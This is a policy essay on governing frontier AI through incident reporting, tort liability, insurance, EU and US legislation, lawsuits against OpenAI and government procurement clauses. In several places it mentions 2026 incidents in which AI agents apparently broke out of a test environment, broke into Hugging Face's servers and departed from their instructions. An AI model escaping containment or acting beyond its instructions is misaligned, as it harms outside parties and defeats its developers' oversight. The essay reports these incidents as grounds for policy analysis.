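Aviation has the best-known reporting system of this kind, and much of its design is a response to an accident. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of clearance that the TWA crew received and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

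In 1976 the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System to collect such near misses. NASA runs it for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes names from the reports. A pilot who files within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. Experienced pilots and air traffic controllers read the reports and warn of any hazards they find.

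Aviation distinguishes accidents, which cause death or substantial damage, from incidents, which could have done so. A small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), which introduced a public database of AI failures modelled partly on aviation's, notes that deaths per passenger mile had fallen 81-fold since 1970. Reporting explains only part of that fall, since engines, navigation and training also improved a great deal, but engineers and airlines learned from the reports what to improve. Most of the events that aviation learns from would never be reported to the state under SB 53, because its definition of an incident focuses on harm.

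Protection for reporters is harder to copy. Hoefer points out that plaintiffs and prosecutors can learn from a candid incident report what failed and when the company knew. California sued OpenAI over the break-in less than four months after the company disclosed it (Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*), and other developers have presumably noticed. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI after training, draws on aviation to argue for separating reporting from liability and for keeping investigators independent of both regulators and operators. It warns that without independent investigators, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

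However, aviation's best-known protection covers individual pilots, while an AI safe harbour would cover companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. If the safe harbour were too generous, a developer could neglect its monitoring, promptly report the resulting break-in and avoid any consequences. A narrower version could follow the aviation rule and protect prompt reports of unintentional near misses, while leaving serious harm and deliberate concealment to the courts. European law currently offers less protection than this. Under the Code of Practice, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the company can still face penalties for what it reports.

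Wider reporting could also produce more reports than the agency can read. Suppose a developer's agents carry out ten million tasks a day and one task in a million ends in a near miss. That makes ten reports a day, or 3,650 a year. An analyst who reads five a day for 220 working days gets through 1,100, so the agency would need more than three full-time analysts for this one company. For ten such companies it would need more than thirty, all with enough knowledge to recognise what is new. NASA receives around 100,000 aviation reports a year and copes because it has experienced staff and decades of earlier reports for comparison.

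Developers would also face costs. Darren Kimura, who runs a company specialising in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that wider monitoring duties would require more staff and technology, and that small developers would find the expense harder to bear than OpenAI would.

So far, California has had the opposite problem. None of the 2026 breakouts clearly met its definition of a reportable incident, so the state could widen that definition considerably before it received too many reports to handle. A state could also require immediate reports only when an agent affects someone outside the company, and accept the rest in monthly batches. That would be easy to administer, but officials would still have to read the batches carefully, because early warnings can look minor. The first sign of trouble at OpenAI, two months before the break-in, was a note in which one agent asked others for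 a missing file.

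## Can liability make developers use knowledge that the state lacks?

Liability leaves the work of recognising early warnings to the developer, whereas an agency that receives incident reports needs staff who can do it. A company that expects to pay for the damage its AI agents do has a reason to take a strange message between two of them seriously, and no official has to know that the message exists. The state's courts get involved only after something has gone wrong and someone has sued.

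### Shavell's four considerations

A government can try to prevent accidents by setting safety rules in advance, or it can make whoever causes an accident pay for it afterwards. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, named four considerations that help decide which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer will face a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

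The case for liability is stronger when companies know more about risks than the state does. Frontier AI fits this description well. An official with poor information will demand too much of some firms and too little of others, while a firm that has to pay for harm can weigh its own risks against its own costs. A developer also has to pay for harm from risks it failed to discover, so a company that isn't sure its test environment is secure may save money by paying someone to try to break out of it. Shavell allowed for an exception where learning about a risk takes expensive research, because firms may do too little of it and a public body could do more. Intelligence agencies, for example, probably know more than any developer about who is trying to build a biological weapon.

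A bigger problem is that developers may be unable to pay for the harm they cause. A company cannot lose more than it has, so damages beyond that do not affect its decisions. Lawyers call a defendant that cannot pay judgment-proof. An epidemic that someone started with a model's help could cost trillions of dollars, more than any developer could pay.

Many of those who cause harm also never face a lawsuit. Victims have to know that someone harmed them, find out who it was, and have enough at stake to hire a lawyer. A person whose savings disappear after a cyberattack may never learn that a model wrote the code. In the worst cases that worry AI researchers, such as a permanent loss of human control, there might be no working court left.

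Liability is usually cheaper to run than regulation, because courts spend nothing on careful firms that never cause an accident, while a regulator has to supervise every firm. But lawsuits are expensive. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, cites estimates that American victims receive only about half of what defendants pay, with the rest going to lawyers and administration. By comparison, about 85 per cent of spending by the federal fund for people injured by vaccines reaches them. Supervising frontier developers also need not cost much, because there are so few of them.

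Shavell saw a role for regulation as well as liability. In the working-paper version of his article, Shavell (1983) thought governments should directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment. His companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, explains why the two work better together. In Shavell's (1984) model, regulation falls short because the regulator lacks knowledge, and liability falls short because injurers may escape a suit or be unable to pay, so each can partly make up for the other's weakness.

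### When the harm is larger than the company

Suppose a precaution costs a developer $200 million and cuts the chance of a $50 billion accident by one percentage point. On average, society avoids $500 million of harm:

0.01 × $50 billion = $500 million

The precaution is well worth its cost. But if the developer can pay at most $10 billion, it would save far less:

0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million

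The company therefore declines, even if it understands the risk perfectly and expects to lose every lawsuit. A precaution that reduced the damage from an accident but not its likelihood would be worth nothing to the company unless it brought the damage below $10 billion.

The incentive weakens further if the company might escape a suit. If victims win compensation only half the time, the company's expected saving also halves. The table shows the saving for companies of different sizes considering the same $200 million precaution.

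| Most the company can pay | Saving if victims always win | Saving if victims win half the time |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 million | $5 million |
| $10 billion | $100 million | $50 million |
| $20 billion | $200 million | $100 million |
| $50 billion or more | $500 million | $250 million |

If victims always win, a company that can pay only $20 billion breaks even on the precaution. A company that can pay the full $50 billion will take the precaution as long as victims win more than 40 per cent of the time.

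The largest developers are now well above these figures. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, and investors value the other leading American developers at hundreds of billions of dollars or more. The example therefore doesn't show that liability is too weak for them. Alphabet could pay for a $50 billion accident, though the loss would hurt it badly. BP survived its 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, whose total cost it put at about $65 billion.

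However, an AI company with a high market value may still be unable to pay victims. Much of that value depends on expected future profits, and a catastrophe caused by the company's models could eliminate it within days. The Californian electricity company PG&E filed for bankruptcy in 2019, when it faced an estimated $30 billion in liability for wildfires. It funded half of a settlement for the victims with its own shares, and many victims received only part of what they were owed.

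Liability therefore gives the richest companies a strong incentive to prevent accidents costing tens of billions of dollars, but is much less effective against accidents costing trillions. It also gives smaller laboratories little incentive to be careful. If a startup with $500 million copies the leaders' methods a year later, avoiding a one per cent chance of ruin is worth only $5 million to it, however much damage its model could do.

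### What a court would have to decide

How much expertise liability requires depends on the legal rule. Under negligence, a victim has to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. American lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula from Judge Learned Hand's 1947 opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A defendant is careless if it skips a precaution whose cost, B, is less than the harm the precaution could be expected to prevent:

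B < P × L

In this example, P is the amount by which the precaution would reduce the probability of the harm, and L is the size of the harm. For the developer above, P is one percentage point, so P × L is $500 million. B is only $200 million, so skipping the precaution is negligent. But the court has to work out how much the precaution would have reduced the risk. If an expert persuades it that the reduction would have been 0.3 points, P × L is $150 million and the developer wins. A judge and jury therefore have to decide whether the company's safeguards were good enough, which is the question that officials hoped to avoid.

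A court has some advantages over a regulator. It considers one accident that has already happened, and both sides pay experts to explain it. The victim's lawyers can demand internal documents and question engineers under oath. The court can also reject an industry's usual practice. In the 1932 *T.J. Hooper* case, Judge Learned Hand held the owner of two tugboats liable for not equipping them with working radios, even though most tugs lacked them. But a court can judge a reasonable decision too harshly because it knows how things turned out. Ball also objects that judges and juries with no particular knowledge of frontier AI would set the first detailed standards for it, on whatever subjects the first lawsuits happened to raise.

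Strict liability avoids most of this, because the defendant pays whether or not it was careless. American courts apply it to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. If a demolition company's explosion cracks a neighbour's wall, the court doesn't have to decide whether the company used enough care. The company, rather than the court, decides which precautions are worthwhile.

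The two rules also give firms different incentives about how much of a risky activity to do, as Shavell explained in a 1980 article, *Strict Liability versus Negligence*. Under negligence, a firm that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so liability gives it no reason to do less of the activity. Under strict liability, it pays for those accidents too. A developer deciding whether to run ten thousand agents or a million would then have to count the cost of the extra accidents, even if it supervised each agent as well as anyone could.

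Strict product liability makes a manufacturer liable for a defective product even if it was careful. In practice it is often less strict, because many American courts decide whether a design was defective by comparing it with a safer one that the manufacturer could have used, which takes much the same evidence as proving negligence. California courts can shift the burden of proof to the manufacturer, which has the relevant knowledge. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* in 1978, once a victim there has proved that a design caused the injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

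Courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) cites an old California tax case in which the court treated software delivered on punch cards as a service because the customer really wanted a service. If a court saw a chatbot subscription the same way, strict product liability would not apply. But in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim against Character.AI, a chatbot company, proceed to the extent that it concerned the app's design. Plaintiffs often plead both strict liability and negligence in case one fails. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI of defective design and of failing to warn users, and makes each claim under both theories.

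Under all these rules, the victim still has to prove causation. This can be straightforward if an agent breaks into a company's servers and leaves a record. It is much harder if a terrorist asks a model about a pathogen, because the developer can argue that a textbook would have helped just as much. A court would then have to judge what the model added, which developers' own biological risk tests try to measure.

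### Weil's proposal

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes liability rules for disasters that no company could pay for. Courts would treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, which would make developers strictly liable. They would also use punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation, to charge developers for what Weil calls uninsurable risk, the risk of harm so large that nobody could collect compensation for it afterwards.

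His reasoning is that a developer should pay for such a risk when it causes a smaller accident of a related kind. For example, suppose a company's conduct creates a one in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, and the company could pay $100 billion at most. The other $900 billion would go unpaid, so on average the company imposes an uncompensated cost of:

0.001 × $900 billion = $900 million

If the same conduct were also expected to cause three smaller accidents, a court could add $300 million of punitive damages to each. The company would then have a reason to prevent the disaster even though it could never pay for it, and the first small accident would make that incentive very clear. The break-in at Hugging Face could be such an accident, because it did limited damage but the same containment failure might have led to something much worse.

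But someone has to estimate the chance of the disaster. If a jury believed it was one in 10,000, the extra payment in this example would fall to $30 million, and at one in 100 it would rise to $3 billion. No court can measure such a chance, and experts' estimates differ by much larger factors. Strict liability was attractive because the court did not have to judge how dangerous the model was, but calculating the extra payment would require that judgment. A defender of the proposal can reply that courts already treat the risk as zero by leaving it out, which is almost certainly wrong.

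American law would also have to change. Most states allow punitive damages only for malicious, reckless or similarly bad conduct, but Weil would allow them without such conduct. The US Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation will satisfy the Constitution. If one of the three small accidents caused $10 million of damage, a $300 million punitive award would be thirty times the compensation. The Court has also barred juries from punishing a defendant for harm to people outside the case, but Weil's extra payment is for harm that has not happened and would affect millions of people.

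### What insurers will cover

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance. In the earlier example, suppose the company that can pay $10 billion must buy insurance for the other $40 billion. The precaution would reduce the insurer's expected losses by 0.01 × $40 billion, or $400 million. If the premium falls by the same amount, the company saves $400 million on insurance and $100 million in its own expected liability, so it has reason to spend $200 million on the precaution.

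Insurance would also move the technical work outside government. An insurer with $40 billion at stake would want to inspect the company's test environment, and could employ people who know what to look for. The state would only need to check that the policy existed and that the insurer could pay.

This works only if insurers can tell whether the precaution reduces the risk, and few insurers seem confident that they can. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one source disputed the figure. That is less than 1 per cent of $50 billion. That year several insurers, including W. R. Berkley and Great American, asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from some business policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions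 for generative AI.

Those exclusions mostly affect ordinary businesses that use AI, but the reasons for them apply to developers too. Insurers set premiums from past claims, and AI has produced few. They also rely on accidents happening independently, as warehouse fires usually do, but one flaw in a popular model could produce claims from thousands of customers on the same day.

The insurance market has failed under similar pressure before. Ball writes that by the 1980s, broader liability had left American day-care providers and makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment unable to afford insurance, or sometimes to get it at all. A legal duty to carry insurance that nobody sells would amount to a ban. Some people would welcome that for the most dangerous models, but a legislature should decide on a ban openly rather than leave it to insurers.

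AI developers could work around the missing insurance market by pooling their liability, as nuclear operators do. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, an American nuclear operator buys about $500 million of private cover for each site. If an accident costs more, the operators of every large reactor must contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at that total and leaves Congress to decide how to handle any further damage. A similar pool for AI would give each developer a reason to care about its rivals' safety. But members would have to show one another how they test their models, and the public would still bear any costs above the cap.

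Even a working insurance market might not make developers much safer. In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued that insurers often do little to reduce their customers' risks. It can be cheaper for them to raise premiums, limit cover or exclude the hardest risks, as they are doing with AI.

### Ball's exchange

Ball would give developers some protection from lawsuits in return for oversight by private experts. A government commission would license private bodies to write technical standards for safety and security. Developers could choose to join one of these bodies, which would audit them every year. Certification would protect a developer from tort suits (civil claims for wrongful harm) over what other people did with its models. The developer would lose that protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or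 if the private body withdrew its certificate.

Ball thinks liability for customers' misuse asks too much of developers. Someone who loses money to a telephone fraudster cannot sue the phone company, and he expects AI to become an equally basic service with even more uses. Courts usually ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the harm, but almost anything people do with a system that can reason is foreseeable in some sense. He also thinks victims would sue whoever had the most money. For example, Manus, an agent sold by a Chinese startup in 2025, used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If it had caused harm, he writes, Anthropic would have been the easiest target, however small its share of the blame.

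The comparison with a phone company has weaknesses. A developer has more control over how people use its product, because it trains its model to refuse some requests and can monitor use. Ball acknowledges that the law regulates many of these protected industries very heavily. Under this protection, victims of misuse could often sue only the criminal, who may be impossible to find. As Ball acknowledges, lawmakers could adopt a weaker form. For instance, the protection could stop at $500 million of property damage, or a court could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

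A more serious objection is that the private bodies would compete for the companies they oversee. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that issued mortgage securities also paid for the ratings. Ball answers that the commission can cancel a negligent body's licence, and every developer it certified then loses protection at once. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid a lax overseer. But this penalty would be hard to use, especially if most of the leading developers belong to the same body, because it hits careful companies along with careless ones. The commission would also need enough expertise to tell a competent body from a lax one before an accident, so the state would still need some technical knowledge.

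Ball's proposal would not have protected OpenAI from liability over the Hugging Face incident. It keeps developers liable for their own use of their models, and his example is a model that escapes from a secure test and harms outsiders. He wrote in 2025 that few people would dispute that OpenAI could be liable in such a case. He and Weil are therefore much closer on the accidents that governments have seen in 2026 than their general views suggest. They disagree mainly about harm that customers cause on purpose.

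### Europe keeps one directive of two

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 that would have made fault-based claims easier to win. A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system, and in some cases could have presumed that the company's fault caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

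The recent incidents have revived the argument. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal. These include who should pay when a system causes harm during testing and how to divide responsibility among the companies that build and use it.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for damage caused by a defect, without proof of fault. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to personal property and the loss of personal data files. If a company builds a defective model into its own product, the victim can also claim against the model's developer.

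To address the knowledge gap, the directive lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once a victim has presented a plausible case. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. A judge can apply the first presumption without knowing anything about AI, because it requires only that the manufacturer refused a disclosure order.

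One defence still requires courts to answer technical questions. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. Developers produce much of the knowledge about frontier models and keep a good deal of it secret, so a court may struggle to tell whether anyone could have discovered a defect.

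The directive would also do little about an accident like the break-in. Only individuals can claim under it, so Hugging Face could not. A model that a developer is still testing has also not been placed on the market. Companies harmed in this way have to rely on national law and usually have to prove fault, which the withdrawn directive would have made easier.

### Proposals in the states and in Congress

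California and New York have moved away from liability. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and would have let the attorney general seek damages. The state's later law, SB 53, contains no such general duty. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in 2025 that banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the state dropped that ban when it brought the law closer to California's.

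The change helps officials as well as developers. To enforce a duty of reasonable care, a state has to argue about which precautions a developer should have taken, while under SB 53 it can often argue only about whether the developer did what it promised. But ordinary tort law still applies in both states, and Ball describes it as America's default way of governing frontier AI.

In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft bill called the CLAIM Act. Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm.

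The SAFE AI Act goes further. Its discussion draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, create a new regulator, place government evaluators inside the companies, and leave stronger state laws in place. The draft came out in December, after the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs (2026) published an outline on November 19 in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) places the Act among the strongest and most comprehensive AI bills so far.

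This clause fits the 2026 incidents much better than product liability, because it concerns what a model did to outsiders rather than what a company sold. How much expertise a court would need depends on the final wording. If developers had to pay regardless of care, the victim would mainly have to prove that the model acted, that this caused the damage, and that nobody had told it to do so. The developer's instructions to the model would settle much of that. If the victim also had to prove carelessness, the court would again have to assess the developer's safeguards. The word "unintended" could also cause disputes, for example when a user had told an agent to get a file by any means available. Combining liability with a regulator is close to what Shavell recommended, since the regulator could deal with disasters that developers could never pay for.

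### The suits against OpenAI

In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, in a suit that treats ChatGPT as a defective product (The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*). Its claims include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and it seeks damages and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026)). The suit concerns what a chatbot said to its users, while a case about AI agents came from California.

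California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reported that Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The complaint also asks for civil penalties. Bonta argues that OpenAI broke the unfair competition law by deceiving customers and the public about its safeguards, and that its way of developing AI is a public nuisance because it endangers the public. The complaint does not rely on a product defect.

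The deception claim takes the less expertise, since lawyers can compare what OpenAI said about its monitoring with what its records show.

Public nuisance is an old doctrine that governments have used against polluters, noisy factories and blocked roads. It suits this case because the state doesn't have to show that it lost money itself or wait for a catastrophe. But the state does have to show that the interference with the public is substantial and unreasonable, which means weighing the danger of OpenAI's experiments against their value. The California Attorney General tries to simplify that weighing by arguing that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". The complaint alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment with safeguards deliberately removed. It adds that other people should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from a company's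 unsafe experiments, which is Shavell's argument for liability in everyday language.

OpenAI's public defence is that the state has singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that since the break-in the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. The claim of being singled out may help OpenAI more with public opinion than in court, because in a negligence case the state could cite the *T.J. Hooper* to show that a whole industry can be careless. But if no laboratory yet knows how to contain such agents, OpenAI could argue that it did what anyone reasonably could. Bonta could reply that OpenAI should then have waited before running the tests.

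Four nonprofit groups had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX a few days earlier. Their suit, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), seeks a court order, not compensation. Private plaintiffs under that law, unlike the attorney general, have to show that they lost money or property. The groups could rely on a 2023 California Supreme Court decision that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to counter an unlawful practice, but the developers will probably contest this.

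Public nuisance cases can take many years. In California's best-known victory, local governments sued the makers of lead paint in 2000, won at trial, and settled for $305 million in 2019. Frontier AI will have changed greatly long before a case that slow ends. A judge can act sooner with a temporary order, but would then have to decide how OpenAI must isolate its agents, which tests it may run in the meantime, and who will check that it complies.

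## Can governments set safety terms as customers?

A state that buys from a developer can put its demands in the contract and refuse to sign if the company won't meet them. This can be faster than suing the developer, since a judgment may take years.

Suppose a tax agency wants a chatbot to answer taxpayers' questions. It can set eligibility rules, such as accepting bids only from companies that have published a safety framework, and ask bidders for documents about how they tested the model. The contract can specify what the supplier must do if the model changes or fails. It can also give the agency the right to audit or test the system, and to end the deal if the supplier breaks the terms. American federal contracts usually also let the government terminate for its own convenience, in which case it pays for the work done so far but not for the profit the supplier expected from the rest.

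An agency rarely needs a new statute to set safety terms, because it can already decide what to buy and on what terms. It also doesn't have to prove that a product is dangerous, whereas a regulator that bans a product must usually defend its evidence in court. A tax agency, for example, can reject a chatbot because the bidder's documents were incomplete. If a losing bidder protests, the dispute is mostly about whether the agency followed its published criteria, which a lawyer can judge.

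### What federal agencies must ask for

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets purchasing policy for American federal agencies, issued *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22) in 2025. It applies to purchases that agencies have put out to bid since autumn 2025. Agencies must test a product before choosing it, as far as practicable, and the contract must let them keep evaluating it afterwards, for instance every quarter. In any independent evaluation, an agency must use its own test data, which should resemble what the system will handle in use. The agency should not share this data with the vendor, who could otherwise tune its model to the test. The vendor must provide the access and time needed for the evaluation.

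These are strong rights, but to use them an agency needs technical staff who can build the test set, run it and decide what a bad score means. The agency may let the vendor do the testing, as long as the agency monitors the work closely and gets results detailed enough for others to verify or reproduce, if practicable. Checking a vendor's test takes less work than designing one, but the agency still needs someone who knows what a good test looks like.

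A second memorandum, M-26-04, requires much less expertise. It carries out a July 2025 executive order under which language models that agencies buy must be truthful and ideologically neutral. Under OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), an agency must request four things from the vendor:

- an acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the model
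- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises training, known risks and test scores
- tutorials or other guidance for users
- a way for users to complain about biased or untruthful answers

An official could check all four items without understanding the model. A frontier developer could also cover much of the list with documents it already publishes, including the system cards that satisfy California's SB 53.

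Agencies can ask for more, such as the results of bias tests or any changes the developer made to comply with foreign regulations. But these requests should concern truthfulness and neutrality, and avoid sensitive technical data such as model weights. M-26-04 is therefore of little help to an official who worries that a model could carry out a cyberattack. Agencies should add the new terms to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticised the memorandum for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts and for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

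M-26-04 also tells agencies to label the relevant requirements as material to payment, so that they can terminate a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a problem. The label could matter under the False Claims Act too, because a contractor that knowingly lies about something material to payment can owe three times the government's loss. An employee who exposes the lie can receive a share of the money recovered. The Supreme Court held in 2016 that the government's label does not settle whether a requirement is material, but the label helps to show that it is. A dishonest system card could therefore cost a company far more than SB 53's maximum penalty.

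### A clause for many agencies at once

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that agencies across the federal government can use, so a clause it adopts can affect many purchases. It published its first draft of an AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March. The draft would have required suppliers to license their systems for "any lawful Government purpose" and prohibited the systems from refusing requests because of a supplier's discretionary policies. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* warned that this would override suppliers' safety policies. The draft did not require suppliers to retrain their models, so it would have affected a developer's terms of use and any filters around the model more than refusals learned in training.

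In June GSA pulled back from the broad licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final clause took effect on October 19 and covers purchases of language models, chatbots, AI agents and office software in which a language model is an important feature. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, and the law firm Wiley, in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, describe its main terms:

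- The supplier has seven days to tell the government about any material change that significantly weakens the model's safeguards, increases its bias or makes it less accurate.
- The supplier has 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause.
- The government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses.
- The government may suspend use of the model at any time.
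- If the government terminates an order because of the supplier's failings, the supplier pays at most 25 per cent of the order's value towards the cost of removing the system.

The right to suspend takes almost no expertise to use. A purchasing officer who reads that a model has behaved badly elsewhere can stop using it immediately and investigate later. The right to test is only as useful as the tests, which the government has to write or borrow. The supplier decides whether a change to its safeguards was material and therefore requires the seven-day notice.

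Suppliers also influenced the wording, though consulting them did not simply weaken the clause. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported major objections from Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia, among others. After receiving more than 75 comments over the summer, GSA dropped most of the language about "unbiased AI principles", which several commenters had disliked, and limited which subcontractors had to comply. But it also strengthened its right to suspend a model. Under the June draft, a suspension would have lasted only until the supplier had fixed the problem. The retreat from the March licence also left developers freer to keep their own safety limits.

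### Europe and California

The EU's model contractual clauses for AI, updated in March 2025, are optional text that public buyers can attach to a contract. They grew out of terms the city of Amsterdam wrote for its own purchases. The full version is for high-risk systems, such as software that helps decide who receives welfare benefits, and a lighter version covers other systems. Under the full version, a supplier must manage the system's risks, document how it works, keep logs, make human oversight possible and help the buyer explain individual decisions. The buyer can have an auditor check that the supplier complies.

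The full version closely follows the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so a town council can demand them by contract without writing its own terms or waiting for the legal duties to take effect. But the council must still describe the system's intended purpose, fill in technical annexes and pay for any audit. The clauses also work better for a single-purpose benefits system than for a general-purpose model that staff use for almost anything.

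California has had purchasing guidelines for generative AI since 2024. Bidders must disclose whether their product contains generative AI and complete a form describing it. The purchasing department's chief information officer then assesses the risk, and consults the state's technology department about riskier purchases. This puts a named official in charge of the check and lets a small department draw on a larger one's expertise. But the assessment mainly covers how the state intends to use the product, so a chatbot that answers questions about park opening hours can be a low-risk purchase even if the model behind it could help a hacker.

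### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The biggest dispute over AI purchasing so far began when the customer rejected the seller's safety limits. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models in military operations since 2024. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still barred them from using Claude for autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the department's head, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused two days later. This account comes from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion.

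A customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can usually buy elsewhere, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within about a day of the deadline. But the government also acted against Anthropic. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. On March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, pointed out that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

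The Pentagon relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to fight in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions in March and ruled for Anthropic again in August. Anthropic had argued that the government was shutting it out for disagreeing with the administration, as Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Lin called the government's record of its reasons "slim" and found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

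The other case, in the federal appeals court in Washington, concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets agencies exclude a product if someone might sabotage or manipulate it to spy on its users or disrupt its operation. In April the court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military purchasing during a conflict.

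On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude posed a risk covered by the Act. Krumins and Ligon (2026) write in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* that the two judges saw weighing the risks of a new technology as part of the secretary's job.

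On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full court. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

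The government has serious reasons to choose a different supplier. An army needs to know that its software will work in the middle of an operation, and a supplier that disapproves of some missions might change or withdraw its model. Many people would also prefer elected officials, rather than a company's managers, to decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. These reasons do much less to justify the ban on all business with Anthropic, which covered even a weapons manufacturer's use of Claude for its payroll.

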